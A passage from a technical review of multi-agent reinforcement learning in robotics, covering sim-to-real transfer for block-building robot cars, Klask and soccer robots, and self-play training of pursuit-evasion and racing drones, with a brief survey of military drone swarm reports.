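| IR² | learned policy | three wheeled robots, 25 × 10 m | Gazebo, up to 340 × 340 m |
| MARVEL | learned policy | small Crazyflie drones, 4 × 4 m | large indoor maps |
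| Rajasekar and Ratnoo | learned policy | none | grid maps |
| Calzolari and colleagues | learned policy | none | grid maps, Gazebo |
| MADE-Net | learned policy | none | grid maps |
| Ribeiro da Silva and colleagues | planned schedule | none | grid maps, Gazebo |
| MACE | planning | none | grid maps |
| PRoID | fixed rule, learned map prediction | none | floor plans of real buildings |
| Jamwal and colleagues | planning | three TurtleBot3 robots, indoor arenas | four maps |

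The hardware trials show that the software runs on real machines, but they include no reported comparison with another method, so every measured advantage in this section comes from simulation. In the IR² trial, the robots communicated only within 3 m and their laser scanners reached 3.5 m. The researchers presumably set these limits to make a small area behave like a large building, so the trial did not test how the policy performs when walls actually block a signal.

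Some of the learning algorithms had earlier been used to play games. MADE-Net uses a recurrent form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and MADE-Net's developers cite a version built for Atari video games. Calzolari and colleagues used a multi-agent variant of PPO that had been tested on StarCraft battles. Soft actor-critic, which trained IR² and Rajasekar and Ratnoo's robots, comes from simulated robot control. All the robots learned their policies on exploration maps, not on a game.

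MADE-Net comes close to a successful transfer, since a training method with roots in games beat a planner, but it did so on a 20 × 20 grid, which is more like a Pommerman board than a building. The planner in Jamwal's study has gone further with a technique from games. Its robots choose their routes by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Rémi Coulom introduced the technique in 2006 in a Go program. Each robot replays the plans received from its teammates inside its own search. The method beat the learned policy in simulation and then ran on three real robots.

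## Robot cars competing for building blocks

Work on exploration robots took at most a general algorithm from games, whereas Tencent's robotics lab used a whole game-training system, TLeague, to train small robot cars. TLeague had already produced the Pommerman agents of Sun and colleagues, and two researchers, Lei Han and Zhengyou Zhang, worked on both projects. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cars, their training and what went wrong once they left the simulator.

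### One block too few

The cars play a game modelled on the block-building video game Minecraft. The arena holds hollow cubes and folding ramps. A car can drive underneath a cube, lift it and carry it off, or unfold a ramp and drive up it to reach a second floor. Two teams each try to build a two-floor structure, but the arena has one block too few for both to finish. A team can therefore win by building faster or by obstructing the other team. In a second task, the cars cooperate to build the letters TPX.

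Rewards come late, as in Pommerman, because a car must fetch and unfold a ramp long before anything can go on the second floor. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), who describe an earlier simulator for the same kind of car in *CraftEnv*, say this delay makes such construction tasks very difficult. In the cooperative task, the 2026 team gave the cars a small reward for each correctly placed piece and a larger one for finishing.

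Little is hidden from the cars, however, because each one receives the position, orientation and type of every object in the arena. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024), which used the earlier simulator, also gives the agent all the information on the map. The main unknown is what the other cars will do next, though teammates are partly predictable because they run copies of the same network on almost the same information. Each car chooses its own actions, but a central controller would have hardly any more information. A physical car's front camera cannot see the whole arena, so the car must get the other positions some other way, probably over a network. The game shares Pommerman's teams, opponents and delayed rewards, but not its limited sight or its ban on messages.

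### Training one team at a time

TLeague runs many games in parallel on a cluster of computers. Programs called actors play the games and send records of them to programs called learners, which update the networks with PPO. Training also used a centralised critic, which probably helped little in this game because each car already sees nearly everything.

To avoid non-stationarity, Zhao and colleagues froze a team's policy once its success rate passed a threshold and trained only the other team. When the weaker team had found a counter-strategy and passed the threshold itself, the two swapped roles.

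This is simpler than the mixture of past opponents that Sun and colleagues used in Pommerman, but it does less to prevent rock-paper-scissors cycles. Zhao and colleagues do not report matches between early and late policies, which would show whether such cycles occurred.

They also wrote rules, called action masks, that keep the cars from wasting time by blocking moves that are impossible or pointless in the current situation. For example, a ramp is open on one side only, and a car finds its position by looking at printed markers, so it has to back into the ramp with its camera facing out. Suppose this takes two turns and a move backwards. An untrained car choosing at random among its eleven actions would get that sequence right once in 1,331 attempts on average. If the masks left three choices at each step, the odds would improve to one in 27.

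In both tasks, the cars learned much faster with the masks than without them, at least in simulation. Masking is common in programs that play games such as StarCraft II, but Zhao and colleagues had to write the contents of these masks specifically for the cars, just as the Pommerman action filter only covered bombs.

### Cars that fall out of step

The training simulator takes one action from each car, applies them all together and produces the next state. On a real floor, a car starting from rest may need a second to move one block's length, while a car already rolling needs less. A turn between two moves adds time. Each car finishes its current action before accepting a new one, so the cars gradually fall out of step.

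Suppose car A is about to leave a square and car B is about to enter it. In the training simulator, both moves finish at the same instant, so the cars don't collide. With real cars, if A starts from rest and B is already moving, B arrives while A is still there. The same joint action in the same state now leads to a different next state, so the transition function T has changed. The policy then has to act in situations that did not occur in training.

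To measure how much performance drops under more realistic conditions, Zhao and colleagues built a second simulator in Gazebo, with continuous movement and cars that finish their actions at different times. It is too slow for training, so they used it only for tests. In the cooperative task, the success rate of plain PPO fell from 96.88% in the training simulator to 46.67% in the realistic one. In the competitive task, it fell from 72.75% to 43.33%.

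### Random stops and new starting points

A short formula captures the aim of domain randomisation. If ξ stands for the settings of one version of the simulator, such as its friction or delays, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_ξ[J_ξ(π)]

where J_ξ(π) is the expected return of π under the settings ξ, and E_ξ averages over all the versions. The cost is that a policy which has to work everywhere can become too cautious to work well anywhere. Zhao and colleagues add that the method scales badly to teams, because a designer has to vary the differences between robots as well as the properties of each one.

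The only randomisation was a 30% chance that the simulator would replace a car's action with a stop. At that rate, only about 3% of ten-move plans run without interruption, so the cars constantly practise being out of step. This is a crude imitation of real delays, because a stop delays a car by a whole move and real cars are usually late by a fraction of one.

Their own method is called Out of Distribution State Initialization. It leaves the timing of the training simulator alone and changes where the games begin:

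1. Train the policy in the fast simulator for three million steps.
2. Let the trained cars play several games in the realistic simulator and record them.
3. Pick three recordings, cut each into five equal segments and keep the first state of each segment.
4. Train the policy again in the fast simulator, starting games from these states.

The cars thus practise recovering from the kinds of confused situations that bad timing causes. This requires only a record of the situations that delays lead to, not a model of the delays. The following table gives the success rates in percent.

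| Training method | Cooperative, training simulator | Cooperative, realistic simulator | Competitive, training simulator | Competitive, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 96.88 | 46.67 | 72.75 | 43.33 |
| PPO with random stops | 89.96 | 50.00 | 73.29 | 46.67 |
| PPO with new starting points | 98.46 | 66.67 | 75.67 | 53.33 |
| PPO with both | 99.41 | 76.67 | 72.08 | 66.67 |

### What the success rates measure

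Each figure for the realistic simulator comes from 30 games, ten for each of three training runs. Random stops alone won one extra game in each task, which is no evidence that they helped. Both methods together raised wins from 14 to 23 in the cooperative task and from 13 to 20 in the competitive one. On a standard significance test, the cooperative gain is significant and the competitive gain falls just short. The test overstates the strength of the evidence, however, because it treats the 30 games as independent when results differed a lot between training runs. For example, the spread reported for plain PPO in the cooperative task is consistent with runs that won two, five and seven of their ten games.

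The competitive rate adds up the wins of both teams. A rate of 43.33% means that one of the teams finished its structure in 13 games and neither did in the other 17. A team that got better at blocking would lower the rate. It is a reasonable measure of whether the cars can still build when their timing is off, but it doesn't measure how well they compete.

Both the drop and the recovery are differences between two simulators. Zhao and colleagues call this difference the simulation-to-real gap "for simplicity", and their headline claim of a 20% improvement in transfer refers to it. They took the new starting points from the same realistic simulator they used to test the cars, which favours their method. They mention that the first policies had a fairly low success rate on the physical cars, but give no rates for physical cars under any method.

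The evidence from the real arena is qualitative. In one game, a car drove into the other team's territory and raised a block to stop that team from building, a tactic that also appeared in both simulators. The cars also learned to steal a block from the opponents' structure and finish their own with it. Nobody programmed these tactics. The blocking in the real arena shows that a strategy learned by self-play can transfer from simulation to real cars, though how often it does is unknown.

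It is also unknown how the cars would do against a team from a different training run. Racing drones trained by competition have flown in the real world, but *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports that their performance against new opponents is hard to predict.

The training framework, PPO, the centralised critic and self-play used for the cars all came from games, and none of the exploration systems borrowed as much. But Zhao and colleagues did not compare the trained cars with a hand-written building program, so their experiments do not establish that these methods were the best way to control the cars.

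### Training for delays or waiting for everyone

Other researchers have measured the timing problem on physical robots. In *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Real-Time Multi-Robot Cooperative Exploration*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained robots with a version of multi-agent PPO in which each robot chooses a new destination as soon as it reaches the last one, without waiting for its teammates. The simulator also makes each robot pause for a random three to five steps between destinations.

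Two real robots explored ten maps, five times each, on a floor of 15 × 15 cells. They took 25.61 seconds on average, compared with 28.48 for robots trained in step and 38.72 for the fastest of four planning methods. The 10% gain over the robots trained in step is modest, perhaps because two robots in different rooms rarely depend on each other's exact timing, while cars that share a ramp depend on it much more.

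When one of four simulated robots dropped out halfway through a test, the team needed 48.88 seconds if it had trained with random pauses of three to five steps and 60.24 seconds if it had trained with pauses of one to ten. Yu and colleagues found little difference between the ranges in simpler tests, so a badly chosen range may slow the team only when something else goes wrong.

*IDEA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the robots wait for each other before each move. Each vehicle signals when it is ready to one vehicle acting as coordinator, which tells them to go once all are ready. A controller on each vehicle also corrects its movement until it has covered the intended distance. A step of 0.20 m in simulation measured 0.194 m on the real floor, compared with 0.134 m for vehicles trained with domain randomisation.

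Liu and colleagues also worked out why such errors matter. Suppose every move ends, on average, within a distance ε of where the simulator would put it. The policy's expected return on the real vehicles then differs from its simulated return by at most

γLε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount and L is the most that the expected return can change per unit of distance. With γ = 0.95, the value Zhao and colleagues used for their cars, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 19. The bound is reassuring only if L is small. For a car that has to back into a ramp, a few centimetres can separate success from failure, so L is large and the guarantee is weak.

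Two vehicles ran each of four navigation tasks ten times per method. One task had a gate that only one vehicle could pass at a time. Judging by the counts of collisions and timeouts, the vehicles with signals and controllers failed 4 of 40 runs, those trained with domain randomisation failed 26, and those using two methods that adapt to the surroundings during the run failed 19 and 20. With signals and controllers, both vehicles also took the same number of steps to finish each task, while with the other methods the average gap was as large as 11.5 steps. A gap of zero is almost guaranteed when neither vehicle moves until both are ready. Liu and colleagues did not test the signals without the controllers, so the improvement may come more from accurate movement than from timing.

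The signals also take time and need a radio link that works at every step, so the method suits a laboratory floor better than a building where the radio keeps failing. A coordinator that sets the pace moves the system back towards central control. Yu and colleagues avoided waiting partly because one broken robot can hold up the whole team.

### Getting the motors right

In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) found that an accurate model of the motors mattered more than randomisation. Klask is a table game in which two players use magnets under a board to move strikers on top, each trying to knock a ball into the other's goal. The ETH Zürich team replaced both players' hands with motorised carriages for less than $2,500 in total. Each agent receives the positions and speeds of the ball and both strikers, so even less is hidden than in the game with the cars.

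The agents learned with PPO by playing against their own past versions, with recent ones chosen more often. Ramachandran and colleagues took this form of self-play from OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2. Agents rewarded only for goals became passive, much as Pommerman agents learn never to drop a bomb. The researchers therefore added rewards for moving the ball forward and defending, and reduced them as training went on.

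The researchers first trained the agents with idealised motors and randomised physics. These policies failed immediately on the real table because they sent commands that the motors could not carry out. The researchers then recorded how the real motors responded to less than half an hour of varied commands, and trained a small neural network on this data. The network uses the last ten time steps (0.2 seconds) to predict the striker's next speed, with a typical error of 0.013 m/s. Policies trained in the simulator with this network, and without randomisation, ran on the real table with no further training.

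The comparison is limited because the experiment randomised friction and the ball's bounce and weight, but not the motors' response, which the simulator modelled incorrectly. Randomising those settings did not help, but randomising the motor delays might have.

The agent still played Klask poorly after transfer, losing nine games out of ten to a recreational player. It often moved in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 cm, partly because the striker lags about 0.4 cm behind its magnet when changing direction.

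Randomisation worked much better when Labiosa and Hanna (2025), in *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, applied it to contact between robots and the ball. They trained pairs of humanoid robots to play soccer in a very simple simulator, in which robots are rectangles that move exactly as told. A real ball moves unpredictably when a robot bumps into it, so they added random noise to those contacts. The real robots already had hand-written software for seeing and walking, and the learned policy only told them where to go and when to kick. The robots scored in 50 of 60 attempts, ten from each of six starting positions. Robots trained without the noise scored in 17, because they had learned to push the ball instead of kicking it.

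Making the simulator more realistic sometimes hurt performance. The simulated robots were about four times their real size, and when the simulator used the correct size, the real robots scored in only 31 attempts. Labiosa and Hanna think too much realism makes teamwork harder to discover. This suggests that a team's simulator needs to be accurate, or at least suitably random, about the few things that decide success, such as ball contacts for the soccer robots and timing for the Tencent cars.

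Labiosa and Hanna also made the comparison missing from the study of the cars, comparing their learned players in a realistic simulator with the hand-written strategy of B-Human, a past RoboCup winner. Over 100 attempts from each of six positions, the learned players scored about 88% of the time and B-Human's players 91%, and B-Human's players were faster from every position. The only opponent in these tests was a robot that stood still.

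## Drones that chase, evade and fly as a group

The Tencent cars received the position of every object in their arena, and the Klask agents always had the ball's position. A drone flying outdoors has only its own sensors and whatever other drones or people send it by radio.

### What a drone in a swarm can sense and send

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements. Research swarms usually consist of quadrotors, small drones with four propellers. Each may carry a camera or a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Neither sensor can see through a wall or a tree, so a drone needs a radio message to learn what is behind one, and its radio has a limited range.

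In *Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone swarm that has to visit several target areas in formation while an adversary chases it. They model the task as a Dec-POMDP. Each drone scans for obstacles and knows where the targets and the adversary are, but it knows the positions and speeds of only nearby teammates. It also exchanges messages with these teammates, which help it estimate the state of the whole swarm. The messages are lists of numbers whose meaning the drones learn during training. Xiang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with all the drones at one altitude.

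A central computer could fly a whole swarm if it received every drone's sensor data and sent commands back many times a second. But a drone that flew behind a building would stop receiving commands, and even short delays would matter, since a quadrotor flying at 3 m/s covers 30 cm in a tenth of a second. If each drone decides for itself, the radio has to carry much less data, because a position and a velocity are six numbers, while even a coarse version of a laser scan has hundreds. The drone can also keep controlling itself when a message is late, though with less information.

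### Two slow pursuers and a fast evader

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*. Two to four drones chase another drone around a circular arena with a radius of 9 m and obstacles 40 cm wide. They have 30 seconds to catch it, which requires at least one of them to come within 1.4 m. The pursuers fly at up to 0.8 m/s, and the evader can fly more than twice as fast. A script steers the evader away from the pursuers and along walls.

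Each pursuer turns what it knows into a grid of 120 columns and 6 rows centred on itself. A column covers 3° of the horizon and a row covers 5° of height. The grid has two layers:

- The first shows obstacles. A cell contains 10 minus the distance in metres to the nearest surface in that direction, or 0 if the scanner finds nothing within 10 m.
- The second shows the other drones, both where they are and where they will probably go. The evader's positions count as positive numbers and the teammates' as negative ones.

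The size of each number in the second layer is

(V / d) × λᵏ

where d is the distance to the position, k is how many steps ahead the prediction looks, V sets the strength and λ, at most 1, makes distant predictions count for less. Suppose V is 1 and λ is 0.9. An evader 4 m away gives its present direction a value of 0.25. If it will probably be only 2 m away in three steps, the direction of that point gets 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.36. The grid therefore draws the pursuer towards the place where it can cut the evader off. If a teammate is already in that direction, its negative number lowers the total. Matignon's exploration robots similarly lowered the value of places that a teammate would probably reach.

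A small recurrent network predicts the evader's path from its past positions. If no pursuer can see the evader, they use the last prediction in place of an observation. The pursuers share their positions and velocities by radio, and each assumes its teammates will continue in a straight line.

A neural network processes the two layers separately, combines the results with 12 numbers about the drone's own motion, and chooses a velocity ten times a second. Every pursuer runs a copy of this network. Li and colleagues trained it with MAPPO. One part of the reward deals with credit assignment by adding the team's average closing speed to the closing speed of its slowest member. If one pursuer approaches at 0.8 m/s while the other hovers, this part is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. If both approach at 0.5 m/s, it is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the team gets a lower reward when only one pursuer closes in. Training began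 with two pursuers, a slow evader and a large catching distance, and became harder in stages.

The table shows how often simulated pursuers caught an evader flying at 1.6 m/s, in percent of about 150 chases.

| Pursuers | No obstacles | 3 obstacles | 6 obstacles | 9 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, full system | 100 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Two, earlier learned system given exact obstacle positions | 100 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
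| Two, simpler network given everyone's true velocities | 100 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| Two, simpler network without velocities or predictions | 79.2 | 65.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| One alone | 0 | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.0 |

Most of the success comes from knowing where the others are heading. The grid mainly saves time. In chases of about 12 seconds, the full system caught the evader 0.7 to 1.8 seconds sooner than the earlier learned system. The bottom row shows a weakness in the test. A single pursuer at half the evader's speed should almost never win, but with nine obstacles it won 72% of the time, probably because the scripted evader got stuck among them. An evader that had learned to escape might not have got stuck.

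Li and colleagues then flew the policy outdoors, with two pursuers against one evader and no further training. Each pursuer scanned its surroundings and calculated its commands on board, which took under 4 of the 100 milliseconds available per decision. In an open field, software added an imaginary wall to the scans to recreate the arena. The pursuers surrounded the evader without hitting anything.

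But the pursuers did not detect the evader. They got its position from estimates that the drones shared, so the evader was in effect reporting its own location. The pursuers also kept exchanging their own positions. Li and colleagues did not measure what happens when messages stop arriving, and they give no success rate for the flights.

### Swarms in service

Armed forces use the word "swarm" for very different things. *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary on the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, calls it one of the most overused words of the war because people routinely apply it to large Russian drone attacks. Drones launched at the same time may not communicate with each other.

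Some drone systems do coordinate. Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones*, an article for the policy institute CEPA, that Ukraine already uses drone swarms, and they urge NATO to follow quickly. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a Swedish demonstration video in which ten quadrotors take off in formation and relay video to operators on the ground. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system that lets drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

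The US Department of War announced in November 2026 that it had advanced software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes an officer who said the program places the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes an American company's demonstration in which a person chose the target and five drones flew the last part of the way by themselves.

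In all these examples except the large attacks, a person gives a group of drones a task and software does some or all of the flying. Execution is only partly decentralised, because one decision-maker sets the group's goal.

It is hard to tell how much of the software is learned. Engineers can program drones to hold a formation or relay video without any machine learning. Trained networks often help a drone recognise things in camera images, but that doesn't mean the drones learned to cooperate. There is little public evidence that drones in service learned to cooperate by trial and error, although armed forces and their suppliers have reasons not to publish such details.

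### Three ways to choose an opponent

Li's pursuers learned against a scripted opponent, but *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained both sides of a chase between two quadrotors in an arena 6 m wide. The pursuer tries to keep the evader inside its cone of view, which is 60° wide and 3 m deep, and the evader tries to get out. A learned policy on each drone sets its total thrust and its speed of rotation about each axis.

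The rewards are almost exactly opposed. At each step, if the evader is in the cone at a distance of d metres, the pursuer receives 6 − d and the evader 6 + d. If the evader is outside the cone, d is set to 6. An evader in view 2 m away earns 8 and the pursuer earns 4, while an evader out of view earns 12 and the pursuer earns nothing. Both also lose points for flying too fast, too near the walls or too close together.

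Each drone receives its own exact position and motion, but it receives the opponent's position only while the opponent is in its field of view. Otherwise it receives a fixed placeholder. The policy stores the last ten observations. At 60 decisions a second, these cover only about a sixth of a second if they are consecutive, so when an opponent stays out of view for longer, none of the stored observations contains its position.

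Tang and colleagues compared three forms of self-play:

- In plain self-play, the latest pursuer always trains against the latest evader, and both learn at once.
- In fictitious self-play, each side trains against frozen past versions of the other, chosen at random with equal probability.
- In prioritised fictitious self-play, the past versions that a policy fails against come up more often. With K past versions and a failure rate of fᵢ against version i, the probability of choosing that version is 0.9 × fᵢ / Σⱼfⱼ + 0.1 / K.

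If a pursuer failed against three past evaders 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, it would meet them in 57%, 30% and 12% of its games. The second term in the formula ensures that it sometimes plays even easy opponents.

Each policy received the same amount of training. The table shows the share of time the pursuer kept the evader in its cone when one of the two followed a script. Higher numbers are better for the pursuer and worse for the evader.

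| Training | Learned pursuer, scripted evader | Scripted pursuer, learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.849 | 0.123 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.830 | 0.061 |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 0.869 | 0.053 |

Training against past opponents made the evaders about twice as good at staying out of sight of the scripted pursuer. The differences between the pursuers were smaller than the typical difference between two training runs of the same form.

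Against learned opponents, however, plain self-play produced the best pursuer and the best evader on average. Pursuers trained by prioritised fictitious self-play outperformed those trained by the ordinary fictitious version against every group of learned evaders, and were the best of all against two of the three groups. Plain self-play pursuers had the best average because they did best against evaders also trained by plain self-play. Each form of self-play had only two training runs, so more runs could easily change the order.

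The plain self-play runs also show forgetting. Tang and colleagues froze the evader from update 10,000 and tested later pursuers against it. The pursuer from the same update kept it in view 73% of the time in one run and 71% in another. By the end of training, at about 30,000 updates, the pursuers kept it in view only 54% and 43% of the time, even though they kept their current opponents in view 91% and 79% of the time. A policy can therefore score well against its latest opponent while losing skills it learned earlier.

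Tang and colleagues also tried three hand-written guidance methods. Against evaders trained by fictitious self-play, the best of them kept the target in view 66% of the time, compared with 68% to 77% for the learned pursuers. The learned pursuers had less information, because the hand-written methods always received the evader's position.

All ten reported flights used the same pair of policies, which Tang and colleagues chose after trying several in the air. The pair came from plain self-play, so the flights can't be used to compare the three forms. Each drone ran its own policy on board, and they flew for a total of 876 seconds without a crash. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% in simulation from the same starting positions.

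Ten flights are too few to confirm that the real and simulated results match this closely. Results varied almost three times as much between flights as between simulated runs, and the average over the ten flights could easily have been five points higher or lower. The real drones were also slower. The evader's top speed (the speed it exceeded only 5% of the time) averaged 3.5 m/s in flight and 4.2 m/s in simulation.

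### A pursuer that could not catch a hovering drone

Two studies led by Timothée Gavin of Thales show what happens when agents train only against the latest opponent and how prioritised self-play can help. In the first, *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a pursuer carrying a net and an evader with identical flying abilities.

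In a large simulated arena, the learned pursuer caught the learned evader 66.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% and 49.2% for the two classical methods. But it caught a hovering drone in only 20.7% of attempts, while the classical methods succeeded in at least 97.5%. Its training opponent always tried to get away, so it had probably never learned to catch a stationary target. It also had no memory, so it could not detect that the target had been staying still. In a smaller arena, it caught the hovering drone in 90.7% of attempts.

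The flight test used one real drone, the pursuer, against an evader simulated in software. A motion-capture system (cameras around the room that track markers on the drone) supplied the pursuer's exact position, and the policy ran on a ground computer that sent commands by radio. The pursuer caught the simulated evader seven times in a 28-second flight. The flight shows that a real drone can carry out the learned manoeuvres, but it did not test sensing, onboard computing or an evader subject to real physics.

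*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) trains three pursuers to chase one evader. Each side plays half of its training games against the opponent's latest version and half against past versions, with harder ones chosen more often. An evader that escapes by making its pursuers crash is a good training partner, but one that crashes by itself is not, so the score used to choose opponents accounts for crashes as well as the time to a catch.

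The following table gives the percentage of simulated chases, out of 10,000 for each pairing, in which the pursuers caught the evader.

| Pursuers trained by | Evader from plain self-play | Evader from prioritised self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a scripted evader | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| Plain self-play | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Prioritised self-play | 93.3 | 88.4 |

The right-hand column favours the prioritised pursuers, because they had trained against earlier versions of that evader. The middle column is more convincing, because the prioritised pursuers faced an evader from a different training run and still did far better than the pursuers that had trained alongside it.

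This contradicts the ranking in *AgilePE*, where plain self-play was best on average. The two experiments differ in the number of pursuers, what counts as success, and how training games are divided between current and past opponents. Tang's prioritised agents trained only against past opponents, while Gavin and Bronz kept half the games for the latest one. This difference may matter, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

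### Comparing training methods in the air

In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm tested differently trained policies against each other in the air. They trained 13 generations of pursuers and evaders in three ways: against the latest opponent only, against all past opponents equally, and against a prioritised mixture that chose opponents uniformly 70% of the time and favoured difficult ones 30% of the time. The pools also contained simple hand-written opponents, such as drones flying in circles.

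Each method's score is the lower of its win rates as pursuer and as evader against opponents trained by the other two methods. The prioritised mixture scored 0.59, uniform choice 0.40 and the latest opponent 0.27. With 60 more varied starting arrangements, the order stayed the same, with scores of 0.44, 0.19 and 0.15.

The prioritised pursuers also had trouble with hovering drones in simulation. Hovering, circling and figure-eight targets shared one difficulty score, so success against moving targets reduced practice against hovering ones. The problem disappeared when the researchers gave hovering its own score.

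The researchers then made 42 real flights with two drones of about 40 g, 19 of them with a learned policy on both drones. In ten flights the evader only hovered or flew in circles, and the prioritised pursuer caught it every time. These are the results of the other 32:

| Pursuer | Evader | Flights | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised | Prioritised | 5 | 5 |
| Uniform | Prioritised | 3 | 1 |
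| Latest opponent only | Prioritised | 3 | 2 |
| Prioritised | Uniform | 5 | 2 |
| Prioritised | Latest opponent only | 3 | 3 |
| Prioritised | Hand-written evader that flees the pursuer | 5 | 4 |
| Prioritised | Human operator | 3 | 3 |
| Hand-written guidance | Prioritised | 2 | 0 |
| Human operator | Prioritised | 3 | 0 |

The prioritised policies did well, but there are too few flights to rank the training methods. Even the gap between catching the evader in five of five flights and in one of three would arise by chance about one time in nine. In the five flights against the uniform evader, the prioritised pursuer left the arena twice. The human steered with simpler velocity commands, so those flights do not compare skill fairly. The flights do show that learned pursuers and evaders can move from simulation to real drones without further training.

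The tests of pursuit differ a great deal in how much of the analogy with partially observable games they carried out:

| Study | Which side learned | What the drones could not know | Where the policy ran | What flew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | pursuers | obstacles out of sight, and an evader that no pursuer could see | on each drone | two pursuers and an evader, outdoors |
| Tang and colleagues | both | an opponent outside the field of view | on each drone | both drones, in a motion-capture arena |
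| Sánchez Roncero and colleagues | both | only what the opponent would do next | on a separate computer | both drones, in a motion-capture arena |
| Gavin and colleagues | both | only what the opponent would do next | on a ground computer | the pursuer, in a motion-capture arena |
| Gavin and Bronz | both | only what the others would do next | in simulation | nothing |

Even in *AgilePE*, the limited view was artificial. Cameras around the arena always tracked both drones, and software withheld the opponent's position when it was outside the cone. A drone with its own camera would also have to recognise the opponent and estimate its distance. Only Li's pursuers flew with a teammate, and they could exchange messages. None of the flights included a partner who cannot send messages, which is the feature Pommerman players find hardest to work around.

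The training method, prioritised fictitious self-play, came from games. It became known through AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which both Sánchez Roncero's and Gavin's teams cite as their source. In both teams' simulated chases, it beat training against the latest opponent, although plain self-play did better on average in *AgilePE*. A claim that the method transfers from games to drones needs this kind of comparison. The KTH flights are consistent with an advantage for prioritised self-play, but there were too few to confirm it.

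### Racing to win

Racing drones compete but don't hide from each other. They fly through a series of gates, and the first to complete the laps wins. Developers usually train a racing drone alone and reward it at every step for getting closer to the next gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, two drones instead trained against each other for a reward that depended mostly on being ahead. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead and 50 for completing a lap first, and lost points for crashing and for violent steering.

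The researchers say they reward only victory, but a drone also earns 5 points for passing a gate in second place. So even a drone that never leads learns to pass gates, and the reward is less sparse than Pommerman's.

The drones learned to fly fast although the reward had no term for speed. They also learned to overtake and to block, flying wide into a gate to force a rival to the outside. When the rival had crashed, the other drone slowed from an average of 5.9 m/s to 5.3 m/s, since it could collect the remaining points without taking risks.

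Competition helped most on tracks with obstacles. The usual reward penalises a drone for moving away from the next gate, even when it has to go around an obstacle. Drones trained with this reward never finished a race with obstacles. Across four simulated tracks, drones trained by competition won 91% of races against drones trained in three other ways.

On real drones, the gap between simulated and actual speed was 0.43 m/s after competitive training and 0.76 m/s after the usual training. The researchers suspect that a learning opponent works like domain randomisation, because it keeps creating situations that a drone training alone would never meet. But each real pairing raced only three times. Against a drone that flew erratically because its training had not transferred well from simulation, the competition-trained drone crashed in all three races, twice while clearly in the lead.

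To handle unfamiliar opponents, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) adapted AlphaStar's league, in which an agent trains against a varied population, in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A learning drone faced its own past versions 75% of the time and opponents from a fixed pool of 20 the rest of the time. Four of the 20 raced as if alone, and the other 16 came from a group of drones that had learned together.

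The drones that had learned together developed a convention of taking different lines through the course, and they almost never collided. But when copies of one drone from the group raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the course on average, because they all took the same line. Similar problems arose when trained teammates in the Prediction Game were paired with unfamiliar partners.

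In 64,000 simulated races between four drones, those trained alone finished first most often but also crashed most often. Their average lap took 4.93 seconds, compared with 4.96 for drones trained in a league. Across races with different numbers of identical drones, 78% of the drones trained alone crashed, compared with 23% of the league-trained drones. If only first place counts, training alone may still be the better choice.

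Geles and colleagues then raced the league policy against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss champion, at up to 22 m/s. In five races against one drone, he completed 53% of the course on average, while the drone always finished. In four races against three drones, he completed 58% and the drones completed 92%. He finished ahead of any of the drones only once, when two had collided. He usually trailed and took growing risks to catch up, which led to many of his crashes.

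Schaepper flew using video from his drone's camera, while the policies received the exact position and velocity of every competitor from a motion-capture system, so the real races did not compare skill under equal information. They also included no drones trained alone, so the reduction in crashes was measured only in simulation. Geles and colleagues plan to replace motion capture with onboard cameras. A drone could then not see a rival behind it, which would make the race partially observable.

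## Robot teams that divide work by auction

Robots exploring a building together share a goal, unlike racing drones, but some teams use auctions in which the robots compete to decide which one goes where. Meisheri and colleagues gave robot exploration and auctions as separate examples, and these teams combine the two. Each robot has its own planned route and its own part of the map, calculates what visiting a place is worth to it, and sends the others a bid. A bid is one number, so sending it takes far less radio capacity than sending a map.

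### A market for places to explore

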